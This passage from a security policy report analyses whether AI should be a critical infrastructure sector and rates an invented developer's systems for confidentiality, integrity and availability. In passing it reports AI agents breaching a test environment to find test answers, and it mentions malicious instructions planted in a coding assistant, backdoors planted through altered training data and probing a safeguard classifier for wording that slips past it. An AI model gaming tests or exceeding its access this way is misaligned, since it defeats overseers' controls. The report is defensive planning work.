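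The number of known cases also depends on how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face attack, and the notices to more than 100 organisations resulted from that review. A company that had never done such a review would appear safer. Using counts of published incidents to judge which developer or type of system is most dangerous would therefore penalise those that investigate and report.

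Near misses are hard to rate because a case report describes the harm that happened, while an impact rating depends on the worst harm that could have happened. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for answers to a test. A hostile intruder with the same access might have tried to alter models or datasets that other developers download, and Hugging Face's remaining defences might or might not have stopped it. The "limited private data" that the agents obtained is therefore a lower bound on how serious such a compromise could be.

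An analyst can instead rate a near miss by the access the intruder gained. This tends to overstate the harm, since some of that access may not have been usable. To correct the estimate, a developer can give a trusted team the same credentials in a copy of the system and see what harm they can do. Without such a drill, the developer should assume that the intruder could have used all the access they gained.

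## The proposal to name AI a critical infrastructure sector

In *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The designation would cover the whole industry, whereas a developer rates its systems one at a time. The federal government already designates 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy and water.

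Designating a sector identifies a group of organisations with which the government will share intelligence, plan for emergencies and sometimes set standards, but it doesn't determine which of their systems are most critical. Energy is a designated sector, yet a grid owner still needs NERC's criteria to decide whether the computers in a substation are medium- or low-impact. If AI were designated, a developer would likewise still have to decide whether the system that stores its model weights is more critical than its evaluation system.

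### Incapacity or destruction

The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure by impact, with a very high cutoff. A system or asset qualifies if it is "so vital to the United States" that its "incapacity or destruction" would do debilitating harm to the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety.

The definition fits a loss of availability well, because an AI service that stops working is incapacitated and a bombed data centre is destroyed. It fits the theft of model weights poorly, because a theft might do great damage to national security without incapacitating or destroying anything.

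It is less clear whether a model that has been secretly altered counts as incapacitated. A lawyer could argue that a model nobody can trust is incapacitated, but the argument works best once people discover the alteration and stop using the model, which is then an outage. In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. If they had run, the product would have caused harm while remaining available.

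The mismatch doesn't matter much for a system that the country can't do without, because once that system qualifies as critical infrastructure, the government can help protect it against theft and tampering as well as outages. The mismatch matters more for an archived model or a research cluster, whose outage would hurt hardly anyone except the developer. On a strict reading, the law would therefore favour systems that serve models to users, whereas most published rules for AI security, including the SL5 Standard, prioritise protecting stored weights.

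Americans for Responsible Innovation says AI deserves its own sector partly because it faces threats that other sectors don't, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and distillation. But the legal definition of critical infrastructure covers most of these losses least well, which weakens one of the main arguments for designation.

### The case for a new sector

The proposed sector would consist of organisations and facilities whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. It has four components:

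- model development and software, including weights, training and evaluation systems
- the data centres and hardware that run AI
- the design and manufacture of specialised chips
- the platforms that deliver AI to customers

Infrastructure from other sectors would count when someone built it for AI, such as the communications lines between AI data centres.

The paper tests this sector against four conditions proposed by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect infrastructure:

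| CISA's condition | The paper's answer for AI |
|---|---|
| The sector's assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society | The four components together produce AI and deliver it |
| Disruption would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, public health or safety | Government, the military, banks, energy companies and programmers use AI, and much of it runs on a few companies' models |
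| Existing rules and institutions don't manage the sector's risks adequately | No authority governs AI's risks on the scale at which people use it |
| The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings | Companies protect their own property, but they can't defend alone against states or protect the other sectors that rely on them |

The answer on common functions is reasonable, but it covers very different kinds of failure. Users notice within minutes when a chatbot service fails, while existing data centres can keep running for months after a chip factory closes.

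Designation would give AI a lead federal agency and a place in the national plan for managing infrastructure risk. Companies would have to report cyber incidents under a 2022 law. They could also get federal services, often free, such as help with incident response and real-time threat intelligence, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026).

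Two of the recommendations come closer to rating particular systems. In one, the lead agency would identify "systemically important" AI organisations to receive priority. In the other, CISA and NIST would classify AI systems by capability, intended use, sector and possible effect on health, safety and security. The paper doesn't explain how to combine these factors or where to set the cutoffs.

### Dependence or wide use

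Most of the evidence for a debilitating impact measures how many people use AI. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional programmers said they used AI tools daily. These figures don't show what would happen if the tools stopped. A programmer who lost an AI assistant would probably work more slowly for a day, which is less serious than a hospital losing electricity and having to start its generators at once.

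Some of the examples also concern a different kind of AI. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and energy companies have long used machine learning to analyse grid data. Many of these models are probably small and run by the companies themselves, so a failure at OpenAI or Anthropic would not affect them. A footnote in the paper cites a 2025 MIT study that suggests few organisations depend on generative AI. In that study, 60% of the surveyed organisations had evaluated enterprise-grade generative AI tools, but only 5% had reached production.

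The attacks and outages of 2026 also leave open whether AI is critical infrastructure. Iran's strike on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March shows that states will attack data centres, but Amazon's cloud runs many services besides AI. Later in the year, outages hit banks, airlines and federal agencies. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes them to patches for flaws that AI had found. The outages show that AI can disrupt infrastructure, but they don't show that infrastructure would fail without it.

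Military use is a stronger example. The US military used AI for real-time targeting in its operations in Iran, and losing such a system during a battle could plausibly harm national security. But the defence department already has authority over the systems it uses, so this example gives less support for a new civilian sector.

The paper's best argument is that many organisations rely on the same few models, so a harm that one organisation could tolerate can be debilitating when it happens everywhere at once. Suppose a hospital can manage for a day without its AI system by borrowing nurses from nearby hospitals. If every hospital in the region uses the same model and it fails, none has nurses to lend.

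A debilitating AI failure is plausible, and becomes more so as use grows. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US infrastructure and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. But the evidence so far is stronger for wide use than for dependence. CISA could test for dependence by asking operators in the existing sectors how long they could work safely without each of their AI suppliers.

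### Overlap, burden and capacity

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects the government to cover at least frontier models one day. But he told Johnson that it could do so through existing sectors such as IT, and he predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

The government has turned down similar proposals before. In 2024 it renewed its list of sectors without adding space systems or the bioeconomy, although CISA had proposed evaluating both. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has unusual risks and no adequate regulator. This reply answers the objection about the bioeconomy fairly well but not the one about space, since the group also argues that AI is embedded in nearly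 every other sector.

Companies may also worry that designation would bring regulation. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designation but warns against using it as a "regulatory hammer" that slows the deployment of useful AI. Designation alone does not impose detailed security rules, but the worry is reasonable because the proposal also asks Congress to have CISA develop enforceable standards with AI companies.

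CISA's ability to do the job is also in doubt. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, wants CISA to lead because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that span them. But workforce reductions have affected about a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), citing Nextgov. In June CISA was hiring again, with an initial plan for 329 "mission-critical" staff, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). Yet in November senators questioned the nominee to lead the agency about further proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

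### What other industries' rules suggest

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare how the US government and industry groups make companies follow security rules. They say they studied seven sets of rules, but they list eight, including those for nuclear plants, the power grid, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards. They conclude that each set needs a capable lead organisation, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it.

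Several federal security programmes had failed for lack of staff or authority. The number of people investigating breaches of health-record rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose. Some federal agencies used uncertified cloud services because approvals were delayed. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the chemical facilities programme, which CISA ran, in more than a decade, and CISA could no longer enforce the programme after its legal authority expired in 2023. This record gives some support to doubts that CISA could take on AI without more staff and a lasting mandate.

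Mitch and colleagues then compare four options for AI:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

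Designation alone would be closest to the last row, because it mainly brings coordination and information. The enforceable standards in the advocacy group's proposal would belong in the first row.

These grades are the researchers' judgements. They had too little public data on security performance to tell which rules work best. They held 17 interviews between January and March 2025, but relatively few were with current employees of AI companies. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety work, partly funded the research. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

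Gekker and colleagues held a workshop where 14 participants scored priorities for importance, and seven other experts rated how difficult each would be. Designating AI a critical infrastructure sector wasn't in the top ten for either importance or cost-effectiveness. But sharing information about threats and incidents, one of the main benefits of designation, came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. This suggests that the experts valued this benefit more than the designation itself, though it doesn't show that they opposed designation.

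There were so few participants that replacing one or two could have changed the order. Staff of Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations. RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias. This conflict of interest matters less here because the paper does not link the recommendation to share information to Irregular's services. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Sella Nevo, a senior author of the ranking, advised Mitch and colleagues on scope and method.

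### What the US administration has done

The Trump administration has coordinated with AI companies without naming AI a critical infrastructure sector. According to *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026), an executive order signed in June 2026 set up a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and coordinate repairs. AI companies can therefore already have some of the benefits of a designated sector.

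In October CISA published a strategy that commits the agency to "consequence-based analysis" and gives priority to the infrastructure most essential to security, the economy and public health. This resembles the method for rating individual systems. But the strategy gives AI little attention, according to Utility Dive, as quoted by The Vanguard USA. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has said the agency will help secure AI models.

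In November, MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division* still put the number of critical infrastructure sectors at 16. A government statement of 2 December, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), listed developers of "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, separately from "our critical infrastructure providers". This wording is consistent with AI not having been designated a sector, but it doesn't show whether the administration has rejected the idea.

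### Britain and the European Union

In September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. It promised a dedicated team of officials to monitor threats and coordinate the response to incidents. The designation covers the buildings where a developer might train or store a model, but not the developer or the model itself.

The UK's general definition of critical national infrastructure is broader than the American one. It covers assets whose "loss or compromise" could seriously damage national security or the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services. A stolen or secretly altered model would fit "loss or compromise" much better than the American wording, "incapacity or destruction".

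The UK and the EU also have rules for technology companies that banks depend on. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. In January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. The EU considers how a large failure would affect financial services, how many important institutions rely on the supplier and how easily they could replace it.

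The first EU list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Google's cloud business and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft both develop AI models, but the EU designated these businesses for the technology services they supply to financial firms.

These tests also start from failure, so they share some of the American definition's bias towards availability. But EU supervisors can also examine how a designated supplier protects confidentiality and integrity. The EU requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts that records which important functions each contract supports and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A similar register of AI suppliers in hospitals, power companies and government would be better evidence of dependence than a survey of how often people use AI.

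## A worked classification of one AI developer's systems

Even after a sector or supplier is designated as critical, the company still has to rate its own systems. This section rates those of Fenwick, an invented AI developer. The ratings are illustrative judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them.

Fenwick's largest model has passed a serious capability threshold. In tests, it gave people with basic technical training real help towards making a known biological weapon. Fenwick keeps the weights secret and is training a successor. Fenwick runs its largest model on servers in the same isolated zone as its weight store and counts those servers as part of the store.

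Fenwick also sells a network of 12 hospitals an agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The hospitals have since cut most of the nurses who used to do this. The agent uses a much smaller model, which is below the threshold and runs on servers at the hospitals.

Fenwick rates a loss high if it could kill people or do comparable harm, moderate if it could do serious harm from which people would recover, and low otherwise. It counts harm to people outside the company and ignores its own lost revenue. There are three final levels:

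- A system is critical for a property if the loss of that property is rated high.
- It is important if its worst rating is moderate, or if Fenwick would reliably detect a high-rated problem and stop it before serious harm followed.
- Everything else is ordinary.

### The seven systems

Fenwick produces new models on its pretraining cluster. The cluster rates high for confidentiality because it holds checkpoints of the next model, which will probably be more dangerous than the current one. It rates high for integrity because a fault introduced there could pass into every model that Fenwick builds from the pretrained model. It rates low for availability because a stopped run delays research but injures nobody.

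The post-training data pipeline supplies the examples that teach models how to behave, including what to refuse. A leak would do moderate harm by showing attackers which requests the refusals cover. Altered examples could do high harm, because they might plant a backdoor in the hospital agent's model, which is trained on data from this pipeline. An outage would do little harm beyond delaying a release.

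The weight store keeps finished models and runs the large one. Confidentiality is high because a thief could run the large model without its safeguards. Integrity is high because the store supplies the hospitals with new versions of the agent's model, and an altered version could rank patients wrongly. Availability is moderate because a failure would stop the public service, but the hospitals could keep using their own copies.

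The evaluation environment supports decisions about releasing models and has to contain the models that Fenwick tests without safeguards. A leak of the test questions would do moderate harm because Fenwick would need months to write new ones. The moderate rating assumes that Fenwick deletes dangerous answers after grading them. The integrity rating is high because a false result could get a dangerous model released, and a gap in the isolation could let a model attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The availability rating is low because a release can wait.

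The safeguard classifier blocks requests for help with weapons before they reach the large model. A stolen copy would do moderate harm, because the thief could search in private for wording that gets past it but would still have to use that wording on Fenwick's monitored service. A hidden gap on one subject could do high harm by letting dangerous requests through for months. A classifier that blocked everything would do moderate harm, because customers would lose the service for some hours.

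The public inference service carries customers' requests to the model and returns the answers. Confidentiality is moderate, since customers' conversations are private but exposing them would rarely threaten a life. Integrity is high because someone who altered the answers could put security flaws into thousands of customers' software. Availability is moderate, based on what customers have told Fenwick, though some may depend on the service more than they have said.

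The hospital agent decides the order in which doctors see emergency patients. It reads medical records, so a leak would do moderate harm. Its integrity rating is high because a patient with a heart attack could die if the agent ranked them last. Its availability rating is high because the hospitals no longer have enough trained nurses to take over if the agent goes down.

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Worst reachable state | Time to harm | Reversible? | Final level |
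|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining cluster | High | High | Low | Undetected alteration | Weeks after a theft; months after an alteration | Theft no; alteration if a clean checkpoint survives | Critical for confidentiality and integrity |
| Post-training data pipeline | Moderate | High | Low | Undetected alteration | Weeks to months | The model yes; what it has already done no | Critical for integrity |
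| Weight store | High | High | Moderate | Undetected alteration | Weeks after a theft; under an hour after an alteration | Theft no; alteration if a clean copy survives | Critical for confidentiality and integrity |
| Evaluation environment | Moderate | High | Low | Undetected alteration | Days after an escape; months after a false result | The test yes; damage outside no | Critical for integrity |
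| Safeguard classifier | Moderate | High | Moderate | Unnoticed gap on one subject | About 60 days | The filter yes; answers already given no | Critical for integrity |
| Public inference service | Moderate | High | Moderate | Altered answers to many customers | Days | Mostly, if caught early | Important |
| Hospital agent | Moderate | High | High | Undetected alteration | Minutes | No, for patients already harmed | Critical for integrity and availability |

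The public service is rated below the top level because Fenwick can check it from outside. The servers that run the model keep a copy of every answer, and Fenwick compares those copies with the answers its test accounts receive. Someone who controlled the service couldn't change the copies or tell which accounts were tests, so Fenwick would notice widespread changes to the answers within an hour. It might miss a change aimed at a single customer, which would usually do less harm. But that customer could be a power company, so this rating is the easiest in the table to dispute.

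Six critical systems out of seven is a lot, but the list leaves out payroll, email and hundreds of other systems that would mostly be ordinary. Rating each kind of harm separately limits what Fenwick has to buy, because only the cluster and the store need the strictest controls on outgoing data, and only the hospital agent needs the most reliable backup.

### The same systems under four other rules

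| System | Fenwick's rating | Federal high-water mark | Nuclear test | Grid's 15-minute test | Capability threshold for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining cluster | Critical | Critical | Critical | No | Critical |
| Post-training data pipeline | Critical | Critical | Critical | No | No |
| Weight store | Critical | Critical | Critical | No | Critical |
| Evaluation environment | Critical | Critical | Critical | No | No |
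| Safeguard classifier | Critical | Critical | Critical | No | No |
| Public inference service | No | Critical | Critical | No | No |
| Hospital agent | Critical | Critical | Critical | Critical | No |
| Total critical | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The federal rule classifies all seven systems as high-impact because each has a high integrity rating. The result differs from Fenwick's only for the public service, because the federal rule doesn't consider whether an alteration would be detected early. In practice, a federal analyst might classify fewer than seven as high-impact because the classifier holds so little sensitive information.

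The nuclear test covers any system that performs, affects or supports a critical function, so Fenwick first has to list those functions: keeping dangerous weights secret, keeping models unaltered, deciding which models to release, blocking dangerous answers and sorting emergency patients. The store, the evaluation environment, the classifier and the agent each perform at least one of these. The cluster and the pipeline can affect whether models stay unaltered. The public service performs none of the functions, but it counts as a pathway to a critical system because it connects to the servers that run the large model.

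The NRC is revising the guide that contains this test, and the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists the new version. A separate draft, the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), would let operators grade critical systems as well as identify them. Systems that perform a critical function would rank highest, followed by those that support one, then those that could only harm one if compromised. Operators would have to consider every control in their catalogue for the "most critical" systems and would have some discretion over the "least critical". Fenwick's public service would rank last of the seven. This is nearly the same as Fenwick's view, although the draft's ranking is based on what the service does and Fenwick's view is based on detection.

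The grid's rule needs some translation, because Fenwick has no high-voltage equipment. If the test is whether misuse would harm a service that lives depend on within 15 minutes, only the hospital agent passes. The other systems fail because their harm takes longer, but two of the results are fragile:

- The weight store fails because the hospitals' servers spend 30 minutes loading and testing each new version of the agent's model. If the hospitals cut this to ten minutes, the store could pass.
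- The classifier fails because a criminal would need weeks to use a dangerous answer. If Fenwick counted the answer itself as the harm, the classifier would pass within seconds.

The capability threshold selects the two systems that hold weights above it, assuming the cluster's unfinished model is at least as dangerous as the current one. It excludes the pipeline, the evaluation environment and the classifier, which hold no such weights, and the hospital agent, whose model is too weak to be worth stealing. The grid's rule and the capability threshold select no system in common, so a developer that used only one would miss every system the other identifies.

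### If the weights were already public

Suppose the large model's weights are already public, while the successor's remain secret. The ratings change for two systems:

| System | Old rating | New rating | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store | High confidentiality | Low confidentiality | Still critical, for integrity only |
| Safeguard classifier | High integrity | Moderate integrity | Falls from critical to important |

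Copying the large model from the store would give a thief nothing new. But the hospitals still get their updates from the store, so an altered file could do as much harm as before.

The classifier's rating falls because anyone with suitable computers can now run the model without it, so it no longer controls access to the dangerous knowledge. How far the rating should fall is debatable. A large model is expensive to run, and an analyst who thinks most would-be attackers could only use Fenwick's service might leave the classifier at high.

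The cluster keeps its high confidentiality rating because it holds the successor. The evaluation environment also keeps its ratings, since Fenwick still has to decide whether to release that successor. Nothing changes for the pipeline, the public service or the hospital agent.

Fenwick now has five critical systems, and would have six under either the federal or the nuclear rules. Only the cluster is critical under the capability threshold. The threshold no longer covers the store, although changing one file there could still kill patients.

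### If the hospitals had a tested fallback

Now suppose the weights are secret again, but the hospitals keep enough nurses to rank patients by hand and have them practise every month. The agent's availability rating falls from high to moderate, because an outage would slow care but patients would still be ranked. The other ratings stay the same. The agent remains critical for integrity, because the nurses would take over only if they knew something was wrong.

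Having nurses check the agent's work would help, but not enough. Suppose the hospitals see 1,200 emergency patients a day, and someone has altered the agent to rank the 12 with a particular condition too low. If nurses independently rank a random tenth of all patients, the chance that they check at least one of the 12 on the first day is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. They would probably find the problem quickly, but some patients could die first because the harm takes only minutes.

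The totals under all four rules stay the same, although nuclear and grid regulators treat fallbacks very differently. The NRC draft lets an operator place a system in the "least critical" group if the plant can perform the critical function by other means. An emergency-preparedness system can even become noncritical if the alternative is independent, immune to the same cyberattack and written into the emergency plan. A manual procedure could meet conditions like these, which would put the hospital agent in the lightest group even though a silent error could still kill someone. To guard against this, the draft tells operators to confirm that the lower category doesn't invalidate their analysis of attacks, but this only works if they have thought of the silent error.

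The grid's definition, in NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), by contrast gives no credit for redundant equipment. A trained nurse isn't equipment, so the rule might not exclude the fallback. This makes no difference here, because an altered agent could harm a patient within 15 minutes whether or not a nurse was available. Fenwick's method has the advantage of lowering only the availability rating.

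### Which supporting systems inherit a level

The seven systems depend on others that Fenwick has not yet rated. The weight store, for example, relies on a credential server, which issues logins, and a build server, which compiles and signs the software that runs on the store. Someone who controlled the credential server could log in and copy or alter any model, and someone who controlled the build server could install software that did the same. Both servers should therefore inherit the store's critical ratings for confidentiality and integrity.

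Power companies have systems similar to Fenwick's credential server. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives authentication gateways and patch management servers as examples of supporting equipment covered by a network monitoring standard. US nuclear rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, cover support systems "which, if compromised, would adversely impact" safety or security. In *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denied the industry's 2014 petition to limit those rules largely to direct causes of harm. Such a limit would also be bad for Fenwick because it would exclude the credential server, which doesn't hold model weights or rank patients.

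Rowland and colleagues use passwords to explain why the process matters more than any single asset. A strong password doesn't help if an attacker can bypass the system that checks it. So Fenwick should give the credential server the top level, but it needn't do the same for every researcher's password, as long as no single login is enough to reach the weights.

A system that inherits a level doesn't have to inherit every procedure that goes with it. Rowland and colleagues note that security equipment sometimes needs an urgent patch, and that the slow quality checks designed for safety equipment would delay it. Fenwick might take a month to approve a change to the weight store but need to repair the credential server the same day.

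A system can also take on the level of another system that shares its hardware. Under the new definitions in the NERC draft, a virtual machine generally counts as a protected asset if it shares a processor or memory with a critical grid system. The definitions that FERC approved take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). By the same reasoning, if Fenwick's credential server shares a physical machine with the booking system for meeting rooms, the booking system needs the top level too. Moving the booking system to another machine would be much cheaper than protecting it at that level.

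### Where inheritance should stop

Without a limit, the top level would eventually cover the whole company. The IAEA expects the strictest level to apply to a minimal set of functions, ideally with one system per function.

A workable way to limit which supporting systems inherit a critical system's rating is to ask what someone could do if they controlled the supporting system alone. If they could copy, alter or stop the critical system, the supporting system gets the same rating for that type of loss. If a barrier would prevent this, and they couldn't switch it off from the supporting system, the barrier gets the rating instead.

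In Fenwick's case, staff can change the credential and build servers only through an approval device, a small piece of hardware that requires signatures from two people. The rule then gives these results for the systems behind the weight store:

| Supporting system | What someone could do by controlling it alone | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Credential server | Issue a login that can copy or alter models | Critical for confidentiality and integrity |
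| Build server | Install altered software on the store | Critical for confidentiality and integrity |
| Approval device | Approve any change to either server | Critical for confidentiality and integrity |
| Code repository | Propose a change, which two reviewers must approve | Important |
| Administrator's laptop | Request a change, which a second person must approve | Important |
| Personnel database | Cancel logins, but not issue or extend them | Important |

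The personnel database shows why it helps to inherit ratings separately for each type of loss. Someone who altered it could lock staff out of the store, so the database inherits the store's moderate availability rating. But they couldn't give themselves access, and they couldn't keep a former employee's login active for long because Fenwick's logins expire every week unless two managers renew them.

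The NRC draft is stricter. An operator may leave out a digital asset if it doesn't perform, support or adversely affect a critical function, doesn't need to be in the same zone as a critical system, and doesn't give an attacker access to a route into one. Fenwick's code repository would probably fail the last condition, since its code eventually runs on the store.

For barriers that close off a route completely, the draft also calls for measures that work without any action by staff or a digital system, such as a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. A diode on the connection that brings software into the store could stop weights leaving that way, but it would let altered software in. Disconnecting the build server between updates has the same weakness. The IAEA points out that even isolated zones need occasional updates by disc or USB stick, which an attacker can use. Fenwick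 therefore has to rely partly on its reviewers, who could miss a well-hidden flaw. If AI agents do the reviewing, two copies of one model should count as a single reviewer, because any backdoor in one would also be in the other.

Thiergart and colleagues call for AI chips that decrypt weights only inside the chip, so that a compromised host computer couldn't read them. With such chips, the host computers in Fenwick's store would no longer inherit the store's confidentiality rating. But Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, still depend on the host's processor to isolate their memory. Until commercial chips meet this standard, Fenwick should keep the host computers at the top level.

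The limit also raises some ratings. The public service is rated important rather than critical only because Fenwick compares its answers with stored copies, so the machine that makes the comparison must be rated critical for integrity. NRC guidance similarly counts a reduced ability to detect malicious activity as an adverse impact. If Fenwick switches the comparison off, it has to rate the public service as critical the same day.
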